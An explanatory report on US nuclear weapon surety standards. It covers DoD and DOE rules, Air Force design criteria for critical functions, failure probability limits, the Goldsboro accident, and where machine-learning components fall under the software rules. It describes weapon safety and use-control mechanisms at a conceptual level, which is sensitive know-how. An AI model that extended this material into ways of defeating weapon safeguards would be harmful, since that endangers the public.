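# US nuclear weapon surety standards: how critical functions are designated, what software may not do, and where machine learning would fall

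## What nuclear surety is and who writes the rules

Nuclear surety is the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons and the systems that deliver them. In the United States, the Department of Defense runs a formal surety program with standards, design criteria and a certification process. It shares responsibility for surety with the Department of Energy, which designs the warheads.

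A nuclear weapon must work when the President orders its use, and it must not explode at any other time, whether through accident, a fault, theft or the act of an insider. These requirements conflict. An extra lock makes unauthorized use harder, for example, but it can also fail or cause a delay when the order is genuine. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the top-level instruction in the public rules, includes both requirements in its definition of surety, which calls for no incidents, no unauthorized detonations and no "degradation of weapon effectiveness".

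The design features, safeguards and procedures that exist specifically to meet these demands and keep weapons safe, secure and under control are called positive measures. Four short standards set out what the measures must prevent, and all the more detailed rules, including those for individual lines of code, derive from them.

### From an order to a detonation

The rules distinguish a nuclear weapon from a nuclear weapon system. The weapon is the explosive device, either a bomb that an aircraft drops or a warhead that a missile carries. The system consists of the weapon, the missile or aircraft that delivers it, support equipment, facilities, procedures, people and any special transport vehicles.

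Only the President can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons. The order travels down the command system as an emergency action message to a crew in a missile launch center or an aircraft. The crew may not use a weapon unless the order is valid and properly authenticated.

The crew then needs codes to unlock the weapons, and the kind of lock varies with the weapon, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014). A permissive action link is a coded lock inside the warhead or bomb, and the circuits that prepare the weapon stay disabled until someone enters the right code. Bombs and cruise missiles aboard strategic bombers have a code enable system, and intercontinental ballistic missiles have a positive enable system that needs a code before launch. Some warheads can also disable their own critical parts, on command or when they detect tampering.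 For some systems, the military removes a critical component and stores it elsewhere until the message arrives. If an allied aircraft will deliver the weapon, the US unit that holds it also has to transfer it to the allied unit when a valid order comes.

After a weapon is unlocked, a separate step called prearming prepares it to detonate. The crew gives its consent, and the delivery system sends the weapon a unique signal, a coded pattern designed not to arise by accident. Inside the weapon, a safety device called the strong link blocks the path to the firing system until it receives that pattern. The Department of the Air Force (2023) bases the safety of this design on the uniqueness of the pattern, and its evaluators must assume worst-case levels of stray power. Even if a lightning strike or short circuit delivered plenty of electricity, the strong link should keep blocking the path because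 the pattern would be wrong.

A permissive action link is meant to delay someone who has the weapon but lacks the authority to use it, while a strong link is meant to prevent an accidental detonation, such as in an aircraft fire. The Air Force requires designers to keep the authorization function and the prearming function separate and independent.

After prearming, the missile launches or the aircraft releases its weapon. Until then, the authorization lock must still allow the crew to relock the weapon or make it safe. Arming then readies the weapon so that a signal from the fuze will operate the firing system. The Air Force requires a positive indication that the weapon has completely separated from the aircraft or the launch facility. A guided missile that cannot confirm it is heading for an authorized target must inhibit its nuclear yield. Finally, the fuze sends its signal, the firing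 system sets off the high explosive, and the explosive drives the nuclear reaction.

The Air Force treats several of these steps as critical functions, meaning they ready a weapon for use. A component that can influence one of them faces far stricter rules, even if it is small or inexpensive.

### The stockpile-to-target sequence

A weapon spends most of its life outside that chain, in storage, under test, or in transit by truck or aircraft. Each weapon has a stockpile-to-target sequence, a document that defines its handling and intended employment from storage to target, and the physical and digital environments it will meet on the way. A companion document, the military characteristics, sets out the performance the Department of Defense wants from the warhead.

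Together, the two documents distinguish between normal and abnormal environments. Normal environments are the expected conditions of storage, transport and operation, which the weapon must survive without losing reliability. In abnormal environments, such as a fire or a crash, the military does not expect the weapon to stay fully reliable, but it must stay safe even if it no longer works. The limit on the probability of premature detonation in normal environments applies to a weapon's whole lifetime, while the limit in abnormal environments applies to each accident or exposure.

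The boundary also includes equipment that never handles a command signal. The Department of Defense's 2014 manual defines the aim of certifying a weapon system as ensuring that the equipment does not subject the weapon to an abnormal environment, send it an unintended signal, or help anyone send it an unauthorized one. A hoist with faulty control software could fail the first of these requirements by dropping the weapon.

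The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) gives two definitions of an abnormal environment. For military operations, it is the one just described, drawn from the stockpile-to-target sequence. For the department's work in its own plants, such as assembling or dismantling a warhead, it is any environment that nobody expects to occur during the operation.

### Who decides what

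The directive at the top of the hierarchy, Presidential Policy Directive 35 of 8 December 2015, is classified. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the newer name for the Department of Defense, the directive provides the basis for a nuclear command and control system under the President's authority. Several Department of Defense texts below it are also classified, though their titles are public. They cover command and control, controlling the use of nuclear weapons, communications security, coding equipment and physical security. The Department of Energy also keeps secret how long a use control device must resist an intruder. Public sources can therefore show how the rules fit together and what they require of a design, but not how strong the protections are.

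Department of Defense Instruction 3150.02, dated 17 December 2024, is the highest-level public document devoted to surety. It sets the four surety standards and assigns responsibilities. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment approves the safety rules for each weapon system. An assistant secretary develops surety policy and oversees certification. The secretaries of the military departments set the design and evaluation criteria and carry out the certifications, so the detailed criteria come from the Air Force and the Navy rather than the Pentagon's central staff.

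The instruction replaced a 2013 directive and revised the standards. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, they had not changed in substance since 1960, and the department wanted them to account for digital threats as it replaced Cold War equipment. Under the instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the department publishes implementing texts and the services revise theirs. The Air Force's two design manuals still contain the older wording, so that wording seems to still govern Air Force design work. This is an inference from the dates, and neither department has announced it.

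Manual 3150.02 sets out the procedures. The program manager for a weapon system designs, analyzes and tests the system, independent analysts check the result against the criteria, and the military department decides whether to certify it. Before a certified system can enter service, the department must also complete a safety study and the Under Secretary must approve the safety rules.

The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the stockpile, is responsible for the design surety of every warhead delivered to the military. After a joint design review, the Energy Department certifies the warhead and the Department of Defense accepts it as certified. The two departments then judge the complete system together. The Energy Department has a voting member on the military's safety study groups and may refuse to concur with proposed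 safety rules. Disputes that the agencies cannot settle go to the joint Nuclear Weapons Council.

This split determines whose rules apply to a piece of software. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) exempts software that the Energy Department produced, maintains and qualified for its own equipment, as long as the operating and development environments are identical to those in which it was qualified. If the same program is moved to Air Force hardware, the Air Force process applies. A similar exemption covers the National Security Agency's keys, codes and algorithms.

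### The Air Force manuals and their editions

Most of the public detail comes from the Air Force, which operates the land-based missiles and the bombers and publishes its design criteria online with no restriction on their release. Its top-level document is the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a five-page policy directive. The department's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sits below the directive and absorbed four older instructions. Two design manuals fall under the 2020 document. Manual 91-118 covers hardware and system design, and 91-119 covers software.

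The Air Force Safety Center, at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, writes this guidance, decides which criteria apply to a given item, and grants the nuclear safety design certification. Both manuals set minimum criteria, and designers choose how to meet them. A program that cannot meet a criterion must obtain a formal deviation.

| Text | Subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Instruction 3150.02 | Standards and responsibilities | 17 December 2024 |
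| Department of Defense, Manual 3150.02 | Safety rules, certification, reviews | 31 January 2014; Change 4, 7 May 2021 |
| Department of the Air Force, Policy Directive 91-1 | Air Force surety policy | 8 January 2026 |
| Department of the Air Force, Instruction 91-101 | Air Force surety program | 26 March 2020; Change 1, 6 April 2022 |
| Department of the Air Force, Manual 91-118 | Hardware and system design | 13 March 2020; Change 1, 1 February 2023; memorandum, 15 September 2023 |
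| Department of the Air Force, Manual 91-119 | Software | 11 March 2020; Change 1, 9 August 2022 |
| Department of Energy, Order 452.1G | Surety of warheads and nuclear explosives | 5 August 2026 |
| Department of Energy, Order 452.6B | Joint work with the military | 5 August 2026 |

The software manual may be about to change. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* reports that more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, industry and other government bodies met for three days to rewrite it. One purpose of the wider round of updates is to keep up with emerging technology. A photograph caption in the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) places the meeting in June 2025 and publication later that year, but a copy of the official file stored on 13 July 2026 was still the 2022 edition. The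 new text is either late or not yet public, and it could change how the manual applies to machine learning.

The September 2023 memorandum changed a handful of paragraphs in Manual 91-118, including the rule that no single operator of a ground-launched missile system may be able to transmit the authorization and launch command. The memorandum was to expire after a year unless the Air Force incorporated it sooner, and no newer edition of the manual has been found, so the changes may have formally lapsed. These dates matter in practice because the current criteria apply as necessary when a program modifies an older system, although the system does not have to be rebuilt each time the criteria tighten.

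The public record on the Navy is thinner, or at least harder to find. The Navy must have its own criteria, since the 2024 instruction requires every military department to have them. One older example is a 98-page handbook that NPFC (1993), the Navy's publications center, issued for weapon systems under the Naval Air Systems Command. A standards catalog now lists it as inactive. Like the Air Force manual, it forbids designs in which one component's failure could prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. That suggests a common approach, but a 1993 handbook for an aviation command is weak evidence about the computers in a missile submarine today.

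### What a machine-learning component is

In a machine-learning component, numerical parameters fitted to data determine the behavior, in place of rules that a programmer wrote. A toy example shows the difference. Suppose a maintenance crew wants a warning when the motor of a hoist is wearing out, and sensors measure its vibration *v* in millimeters per second and its temperature *t* in degrees Celsius. A programmer might write a rule: warn if *v* is above 5. A machine-learning version might instead compute a score,

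*s* = 0.8*v* + 0.05*t* − 6,

and warn if *s* is above zero. At a vibration of 4.5 and a temperature of 40 the score is −0.4, and the component stays silent. At the same vibration and a temperature of 60 the score is 0.6, and it warns. No engineer chose the 0.8, the 0.05 or the 6. A fitting procedure found them by searching for values that best separated past motors that failed from those that did not, and different records would have produced different values. With three parameters a reviewer can still work out what the component will do. A large neural network has billions, and reading them one by one reveals very little.

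A frozen component keeps the parameters it had when training ended, so the hoist monitor would give the same answer to the same readings next year as it does today. A component that keeps learning adjusts its parameters in service, perhaps after every repair. A parameter might move from 0.8 to 0.6, which would change the warnings even though nobody has changed the code.

Department of the Air Force Manual 91-119 classifies external parameters, configuration files and data files as software when they affect what a weapon system does. The passage does not mention learned parameters, but on a plain reading it includes them, so the three numbers in the hoist monitor would need the same scrutiny as the line of code that uses them. Certification examiners have a fixed set of numbers to examine if the component is frozen, but if it keeps learning, the numbers in use will no longer be the ones they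 approved.

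## The four surety standards and the definitions behind them

Department of Defense Instruction 3150.02 sets out four surety standards, each one sentence long. Each addresses a different kind of event: an accident involving a weapon, deliberate unauthorized activation, unintended activation caused by a fault, or an intruder gaining access to a weapon or the systems around it.

### Four kinds of event

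Under the accident standard, weapons involved in accidents or incidents must not produce a nuclear yield. The same applies to jettisoned weapons, which a crew has deliberately released, unarmed, from an aircraft or other carrier in an emergency. One positive measure against a nuclear yield is one-point safety, a property of the warhead's design. The high explosive has to detonate in a controlled pattern to drive the nuclear reaction. If a bullet sets it off at only one point, a one-point-safe warhead should release almost no nuclear energy. The Department of Defense's 2014 manual requires the nuclear design itself to have this property, without relying on a separate safety device.

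As worded, the accident standard covers only nuclear yield. If a fuel fire set off the high explosive and scattered plutonium across an airfield, the accident would be serious but would not violate the standard.

The deliberate-use standard requires the military to prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except when carrying out emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority. The standard has already failed if an insider prearms a bomb and then stops. Coded locks and the two-person rule help prevent this. The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present at any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise, and each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorized step. The Department of Defense bars anyone with access to Sigma 14 information, which covers ways of bypassing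 a weapon's protections, from serving on these two-person teams. Personnel may depart from most safety rules in an emergency, but not from the rule that requires a valid order.

The inadvertent-use standard covers the same four steps when they happen without anyone's intent, "in all normal and credible abnormal environments". The unique signal that operates the strong link is one safeguard against this. A wiring fault that prearmed a bomb on a parked aircraft would breach the standard even without an accident or any yield. The instruction does not define "credible", so someone has to judge which fires, crashes and lightning strikes a design must withstand. Much of that judgment rests on the stockpile-to-target sequence.

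The access standard is the one that changed in December 2024. It now requires the military to prevent unauthorized access or actions "by physical or digital means" that may result in the loss of a weapon or in someone prearming, arming, launching or releasing it without authority. Fences, locks and guard forces are the traditional measures. The access standard overlaps with the deliberate-use standard but applies earlier. An intruder who reaches a bomb with a bag of tools has breached the access standard, even if guards catch him before he prearms the weapon.

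### What the defined terms mean

The instruction's glossary defines safety more narrowly than everyday usage does, as the use of engineering and management techniques to protect nuclear weapons against the risks in their environments, "within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time, and cost". The definition mentions the weapon but not the people near it, and it allows a designer to reject a precaution that costs too much or would stop the weapon from working as intended.

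Security is protection against theft, diversion or loss of custody of a weapon system, and against unauthorized access, sabotage and malicious damage. Control is broader and includes directing nuclear forces so that nobody uses them without authority, and keeping or regaining physical hold of the weapons. Recapturing a stolen bomb therefore falls under both control and security. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive that the instruction replaced, defined control as use control and nuclear command and control, which together kept "absolute control" of the weapons at all times. The 2024 definition drops "absolute" and allows for the military losing control and having to restore it.

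Use control is the part of control that determines whether a weapon will work for the person trying to use it. Its measures must allow authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use. A coded lock that jams when the crew enters the right code fails as use control, even if no thief could open it. Because measures may delay unauthorized use rather than prevent it, a lock only has to hold until guards arrive.

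To count as a positive measure, a feature or procedure must exist "expressly for the purpose" of ensuring safety, security and control. Read strictly, this phrase excludes incidental benefits. Suppose the doors of a weapons bay shield a bomb from lightning, but the designers fitted them only to reduce drag. The shielding would not count as a positive measure unless the designers adopted it as one and maintained it for that reason. This reading is an inference from the definition, and neither the instruction nor the manual gives such an example.

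All four standards require the military to "prevent" something, but the glossary defines preventing an event as only minimizing the possibility that it will occur, without any absolute assurance that it will not. In the 2014 manual, positive measures likewise give acceptable, not absolute, assurance, and designers apply them in layers so that no single failure defeats the whole system.

In its 2009 surety order, the Department of Energy reached much the same position while keeping the ordinary meaning of "prevent". It conceded that nobody can guarantee absolute assurance and set the aim of making the specified consequences as unlikely as reasonably practicable. Its 2026 order keeps the concession, and both orders still make prevention a primary goal.

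An examiner who follows either text cannot demand proof that an event is impossible. But "minimize" sets no threshold, so two honest examiners could disagree about when a designer has done enough. The numerical limits in the 2014 manual settle part of this question, but they cover component malfunctions and one-point detonations, not the acts of an intruder, so the examiner has to rely far more on judgment for deliberate acts.

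### When safety and security conflict

A storage building for bombs might have doors that open from the inside with one push, and from the outside with a key that the base's firefighters carry. In a fire, workers could escape quickly and firefighters could cool the weapons before the heat reached the high explosive. But the doors would also save time for a thief who had stolen the key or had an accomplice inside. A heavy door with a timed lock would slow both the thief and the firefighters.

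The instruction describes safety, security and control as interrelated and forbids decisions about one "without consideration of the effect of those decisions on the others". It ranks neither safety nor security above the other. The designers of the storage building could keep the quick doors and add an alarm and an armed escort for the fire crew, or keep the heavy door and install sprinklers. They would break the rule if the fire safety team chose the doors without asking the security team.

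The 2014 manual contains a conflict of this type. One of its security objectives is to prevent, as far as possible, radiological contamination from the "security operations necessary to recapture or recover a weapon". Guards who fire on thieves to recover a bomb may damage it, so the manual also makes safety a significant consideration in the design of security systems.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996), a chapter of an earlier manual, went further by requiring use control features to ensure positive control of the system "without the degradation of safety". A coded lock that kept thieves out but added a new electrical path to the detonators would presumably have violated this requirement.

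The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) contains the newest rule on tradeoffs. It requires the department and its contractors to check each control for harm to the other aspects of surety, and to document the tradeoff at the appropriate level of decision. The order's 2024 predecessor, which has the same title, required the check but did not mention documenting the tradeoff. A written record lets later reviewers see who accepted the tradeoff and why.

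### The wording from 1996 to 2024

The four standards predate the three texts compared below. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program* (1996) reissued them from existing policy. The department certified that directive as current in 2004, and the 2013 directive replaced it.

| Subject | 1996 directive | 2013 directive | 2024 instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the four standards | Safety standards | Surety standards | Surety standards |
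| Access standard | Ensure adequate security | Ensure adequate security | Prevent unauthorized access or actions, by physical or digital means |
| Matters to weigh together | Safety, security, survivability, use control | Safety, security, control | Safety, security, control |
| Safeguards within positive measures | Controls including physical security and coded systems | Physical safeguards | Safeguards |
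| Meaning of "prevent" | No definition | Minimize the possibility | Minimize the possibility |
| Software in the policy list of things to certify | No | Yes | Yes |

The standards on accidents, deliberate use and inadvertent use are almost identical in all three texts. This fits the department's claim that nothing of substance had changed since 1960, though the comparison covers only the later part of that period. The 2013 name change made little difference to the standards, because the 1996 "safety" standards already included one on security. The process also covered software before 2013, since the 1996 manual had examiners certify computer hardware, firmware and software as part of the equipment.

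Before 2024, the access standard required "adequate security" and left a separate directive on protecting nuclear weapons to determine what was adequate. The 2024 version names the acts that the military must prevent and the results it wants to avoid. It also adds digital means, which the glossary defines as methods of logical access to information technology, operational technology and interfaces. Logical access means access through a system's data and commands rather than physical access. The definition extends to hardware and firmware, so it would cover a malicious chip fitted in a factory as well as a stolen password.

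Several smaller edits go in the same direction. The definition of positive measures no longer includes the word "physical" before "safeguards", and the stockpile-to-target sequence now covers digital environments as well as physical ones. One edit seems to go the other way, by narrowing the 2013 directive's ban on intentionally exposing weapons to abnormal environments. The 2024 instruction prohibits intentional exposure only to abnormal *physical* environments. The department doesn't explain the change, but it may have wanted to allow testers to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

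A new definition of "incident" may change what the accident standard covers without changing the standard's wording. In 2013, an incident was any unexpected event that might do harm, including bad weather and honest mistakes. The 2024 glossary defines a nuclear weapon incident as an intentional act involving suspected adversary, criminal or terrorist activity. If that definition applies to the accident standard, the standard now covers two distinct cases, a weapon in a crash and a weapon under attack, and requires that neither produce a yield.

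### Remote attacks and the meaning of access

The 2024 glossary still defines unauthorized access as close physical proximity that gives someone the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or damage it. The definition of close proximity excludes possessing or using stand-off weapons from outside the exclusion area, the controlled zone around a weapon. Under this definition, someone who attacks a weapon's computers from another country therefore does not gain access to the weapon.

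The access standard still covers him because it also applies to unauthorized *actions*, a term the glossary leaves undefined. Sending false commands through a maintenance network to a missile's launch equipment is an unauthorized action by digital means, and it may result in a launch. The deliberate-use standard would also cover this attack under its older wording, which does not specify how the person acts. Digital means can also produce physical access. An attacker who takes over a gate's badge reader and lets an accomplice through has caused unauthorized access by digital means, in the full sense of both terms.

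Other attacks are harder to classify. Suppose an attacker corrupts a file so that a missile will not launch when the President orders it to. Nobody has stolen the weapon or armed it without authority, so the attack produces none of the results listed in the access standard, unless "loss" includes the loss of a working weapon. The general definitions still cover it, because security includes protection against sabotage, and surety includes avoiding any degradation of the weapon's effectiveness. An attack that only copies files is also a doubtful case, although an examiner could argue that the stolen information may later lead to an unauthorized launch. These readings are inferences from the text, since the department has published no examples.

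The department could have closed the gap by adding logical access to the definition of access. It does not explain why it kept the definition limited to physical access, but the change would have had wide effects. The personnel reliability program, which screens people for nuclear duties, applies to anyone who has or controls access to nuclear weapons. If a login counted as access, many network technicians might come under that program and perhaps under the two-person rule.

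### When the new wording takes effect

Under paragraph 1.3 of the instruction, the new wording does not take effect until the department and the services have revised their own texts, and the existing implementing texts remain in force until then. The paragraph does not name these texts, but Manual 3150.02 is almost certainly one of them, because the instruction relies on it for safety rules, certification and reviews.

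A copy of the manual stored in May 2025, five months after the instruction took effect, still had the old requirement for "adequate security". It also cited the 2013 directive, which the instruction had canceled, as the source of its policy. Paragraph 1.3 keeps the manual in effect until a new one supersedes it. Anyone applying the standards to a component should therefore check the date of the current manual first, and then the date of the service's design criteria. If either predates December 2024, the older access standard probably still governs. Paragraph 1.3 leaves open whether the new wording could bind the Air Force before the Navy had revised its rules, or whether it binds no service until all of them have revised theirs.

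On a plain reading, the delay applies only to the standards, not to the rest of the instruction. The military departments must already submit assessments of digital, supply chain and emerging technology risks, which feed into annual reports to the President and Congress. The National Security Agency must look for vulnerabilities in the software, firmware and hardware of nuclear weapon systems, and the Pentagon's head of operational testing must conduct independent cybersecurity assessments. The 2013 directive also listed information assurance among the layers of protection. A program under the old access standard therefore cannot ignore digital attacks, even though the standard does not mention them.

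### The Department of Energy's standards for warheads

The Department of Energy has six surety standards of its own. Four govern nuclear explosive operations, meaning any activity with a nuclear explosive, such as assembling a warhead, taking one apart or moving it by road. The other two govern the design of new and refurbished weapons. In its August 2026 order, the Department of Energy requires operations to meet these four standards:

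- A positive measure must interrupt each credible scenario that leads to an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the main high explosive.
- An independent positive measure must interrupt the same scenario if the first measure fails.
- Positive measures must prevent unauthorized access, intentional physical damage, misuse and theft.
- Positive measures must prevent malicious acts that could lead to deliberate unauthorized use.

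For example, suppose technicians have to lift a heavy tool over an open warhead. The tool might fall, strike the high explosive and set it off. A tether could keep the tool from falling, and a hard cover could protect the explosive if it fell anyway. If the tether and the cover hang from the same hook, they are not independent, because the hook's failure would defeat both. The department prefers to eliminate the hazard, perhaps with a procedure that never brings the tool over the warhead. Where that is impractical, it favors engineered measures over administrative ones, and passive devices over active ones. If a plant cannot provide two independent measures but achieves adequate safety in some other way, the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security must approve the work.

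The Department of Defense standards do not specify a number of barriers. They also focus on nuclear yield and the steps that lead to it, while the Energy Department's safety standards also cover the high explosive. The plutonium fire on the airfield would not violate the military's accident standard, but a similar event in an assembly plant would violate the Energy Department's. The Energy Department's two-barrier rule is fairly new. In 2009, the department required one set of controls to prevent dangerous conditions and another to prevent a detonation if those conditions arose, but it did not state that the two sets had to be independent.

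For new and refurbished weapons, the design itself must prevent a nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the high explosive in an adverse environment or after an unauthorized act. The department has softened the wording of the last standard, which concerns malicious acts. In 2009, weapons "must" have design attributes to prevent deliberate unauthorized use, but in the 2026 order they "should" have them, consistent with a classified attachment. The public cannot tell whether the attachment is strict enough to make up for the weaker verb.

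None of the six standards mentions digital attack. The department deals with it through digital assurance, a set of practices and controls to make sure that digital technology meets its requirements and that nobody has subverted it. It covers software, processors, memory devices and communication links inside the weapon, as well as the systems that designers and plants use to develop, build and test the weapon. It would therefore cover a corrupted test program that passed a faulty safety switch, even though the program never enters a warhead. Digital assurance supports a wider effort called Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, which aims to prevent, detect and limit subversion from design to dismantlement, including through the supply chain.

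The Energy Department uses the term "denial of authorized use" for any unauthorized act that would stop a weapon from working when the proper authority orders its use. This kind of attack fits awkwardly within the military's access standard. According to the department's surety order, the possible effects include a *perception* that critical components are not working properly. An attacker could therefore deny authorized use by making a monitoring screen show a fault in a working weapon, because the crew might then take the weapon out of service.

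Digital assurance's place within surety is a little unclear. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015) divided surety into safety, security and use control. The 2024 and 2026 versions still define surety by those three parts, but they add digital assurance as a fourth aspect in the requirement to check for harmful side effects. A warhead designer who adds a digital feature therefore has to check its effect on all four.

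## Identifying the critical functions and their failure limits

Department of the Air Force Manual 91-118 treats six functions as critical: the four steps in the surety standards (prearming, arming, launching and releasing), plus authorization and navigation validation. To classify a component, an examiner first has to ask which of the six it could affect.

Two general rules cover every function except navigation validation. Under the single-component rule, the failure or accidental operation of one component must not authorize the use of a weapon system, or prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. Under the two-error rule, two independent human errors or unauthorized acts must not cause any of those results before an authorized nuclear action begins.

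### The six functions

**Authorization** is the function controlled by coded locks, such as the permissive action link in a bomb or the enable device in the land-based Minuteman missile. It must be independent of prearming, and in a ground-launched missile the information that authorizes a launch must also be separate from the information that commands it. A relay that sticks closed in the lock must not by itself unlock the weapon, and neither must a pair of errors, such as a technician leaving a test plug in place and a crew member later entering a code by mistake. The lock must also reveal any attack with an indicator that stays on until authorized personnel reset it.

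**Prearming** prepares the weapon to detonate and must begin with the crew's deliberate consent. If the weapon uses a unique signal, the equipment that generates the signal must not hold the information needed to produce it before the moment of use, and must erase that information after sending the signal. A computer fault at any other time then cannot send the signal, because the information is not in memory. On an aircraft, a tripped circuit breaker must not activate prearming or any other critical function.

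Three independent commands control a missile launch. One arms the ignition system, one makes it safe, and one ignites the motor. The ignition command must do nothing unless the arm command has come first. The absence of an "arm" or "safe" signal does not count as the other command, so a broken wire cannot be mistaken for either. The device that protects the motor responds only to a unique signal from outside the missile, so a fault inside the missile should not be able to arm it.

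An accident in South Dakota in December 1964 involved a much simpler fault. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes a routine check of a Minuteman missile's security electronics in which someone repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse. This fired one of the missile's retrorockets, though nobody had commanded it to fire. The missile did not launch, but the reentry vehicle, with its warhead inside, fell about 75 feet to the floor of the silo.

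**Releasing** a weapon from an aircraft takes two independent commands, one to unlock the weapon and one to release it. A mechanical lock must hold the weapon even if the release mechanism pushes with its full force. The lock and its controls must be independent of the release system and of the electrical connections to the weapon. Unlocking takes two separate human actions, and the lock must close again if it loses power. A short circuit in the release wiring should therefore leave the weapon attached to the aircraft.

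**Arming** normally follows launch or release, when the weapon senses the environment its designers intended. A sensing device keeps power from the arming and fuzing system until it detects the launch or release, so one faulty sensor elsewhere should not be able to arm a weapon on the ground. Guided weapons carried by aircraft also need a "good transfer alignment" signal, which confirms that the weapon's navigation system has correctly received position and motion data from the aircraft. The design must prevent false alignment signals and stop anyone from bypassing the arming system.

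**Navigation validation** compares the authorized target data with the weapon's calculation of where it is and where it is going. A guided bomb must receive the validation signal after release and before it can arm, and the system must withhold the signal if the bomb cannot reach the specified target area. Wrongly withholding the signal wastes the weapon, but wrongly issuing it could allow a detonation in the wrong place. The single-component and two-error rules do not list this function, which suggests that the manual allows a design in which one failed part produces a false signal, as long as this is unlikely enough.

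The Air Force requires that authorization, bomb prearming, arming a rocket's ignition system and unlocking a release system be reversible. It does not require this of warhead arming or navigation validation, which happen after the weapon is launched or released.

### Blocking energy and requiring information

Designers can control a critical function in two ways. Under energy control, a device operates when it receives enough power of the right kind, and safety depends on keeping that power away from it. Under information control, a device operates only when it receives its unique signal.

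Suppose a prearming switch closes whenever it receives 28 volts. Many other wires in an aircraft might carry 28 volts, and a crushed cable could connect one of them to the switch. The designer's main defense is separation, and the Air Force requires energy control circuits to be physically and electrically isolated from all other circuits. It also limits test current to a tenth of the highest level known not to fire the most sensitive device. These precautions work well while the aircraft is intact, but a crash can destroy the separation.

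According to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994), the first edition of Manual 91-118, older weapons used energy control, while many deployed systems and those in development used information control or a combination of the two. The manual gives no reason for the shift, but its evaluation rules suggest one. With energy control, the evaluator has to trust the barriers around the power. With information control, the evaluator assumes that stray power has already got past the barriers, so safety depends on the pattern.

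A hypothetical pattern of 20 events, each with two possible values, would be one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. If stray electricity behaved like a series of coin tosses, a burst of 20 events would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the right pattern. Real faults are less random, since a shorted wire may hold a steady voltage and a loose contact may switch on and off at regular intervals. Designers have to choose patterns that do not resemble the signals a fault is likely to produce.

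Information control moves some of the danger from the power lines to the place where the pattern is stored or generated. A computer that permanently held the whole pattern could send it by mistake, even with good wiring. This is presumably why the Air Force forbids storing authorization, launch or prearm signals in a directly usable form within the weapon system.

A good pattern does not help if a fire melts the strong link that checks it. For this case, the 1994 manual describes a second device, the weak link, which is a part such as a capacitor that the firing system needs to work. Heat destroys the weak link before the strong link fails, so the weapon can no longer fire. Designers place the two links together so that they experience the same conditions at the same time.

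### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from it. Each had a yield of about 4 megatons. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the bombs' safety equipment, examined the remains and reported the following month. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes one of their reports.

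In the first bomb, the breakup pulled the safing pins from a generator that supplied electric power, which normally could not happen until a person acted. The bomb then went through its usual sequence, including opening its parachute and activating a battery, and landed almost intact. It did not detonate, because its Arm/Safe switch was in the "safe" position.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the indicator drum of the bomb's Arm/Safe switch to "armed", but it also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate.

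Parker Jones, a Sandia safety official, reviewed the 1961 Goldsboro accident in 1969. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb. One was not effective in the air and the aircraft's breakup had defeated two others, which left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". Wellerstein's *The Final Switch: Goldsboro, 1961* (2013) explains that Jones was checking a popular account of the accident. He found major errors in it, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that at least one bomb had come close to detonating.

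The switch on the first bomb worked exactly as its designers intended, but the second bomb shows how fragile that protection was, since the crash turned the same kind of switch toward "armed". The second bomb's arming sequence stopped early, but the first bomb went through most of its sequence. The outcome would have been much worse if a single bomb had gone through most of the sequence, its switch had also turned, and its contacts had survived.

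Two of the four mechanisms failed because of the same event, so they were not independent in that kind of accident, and the four together gave less protection than their number suggested. The single-component rule alone would not prevent this, because a designer could satisfy it with two switches that both fail in the same crash.

### The published limits

The manual also sets numerical limits for each function except authorization. The first eight rows below limit the chance that faults activate a function or send stray signals to the weapon. The last three limit the chance of an unintended nuclear yield, which the Air Force defines as more than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

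| Event | Probability must be below | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent prearm signal | 1 in 1 million | Per delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime |
| Arming system failure after prearming but before launch or release | 1 in 10,000 | Per prearmed weapon |
| Accidental ignition of a missile's propulsion system | 1 in 10 million | Per missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-launched missile | 1 in 1 trillion | Per missile, over the system's lifetime |
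| Inadvertent release or jettison, lock closed | 1 in 1 million | Per weapon station, over the system's lifetime |
| Inadvertent release or jettison, lock open | 1 in 1,000 | Per unlocking |
| Erroneous transfer alignment or navigation validation signal | 1 in 1,000 | Per missile |
| Stray power or messages, other than the prearm signal, reaching the weapon | 1 in 10,000 | Per delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime |
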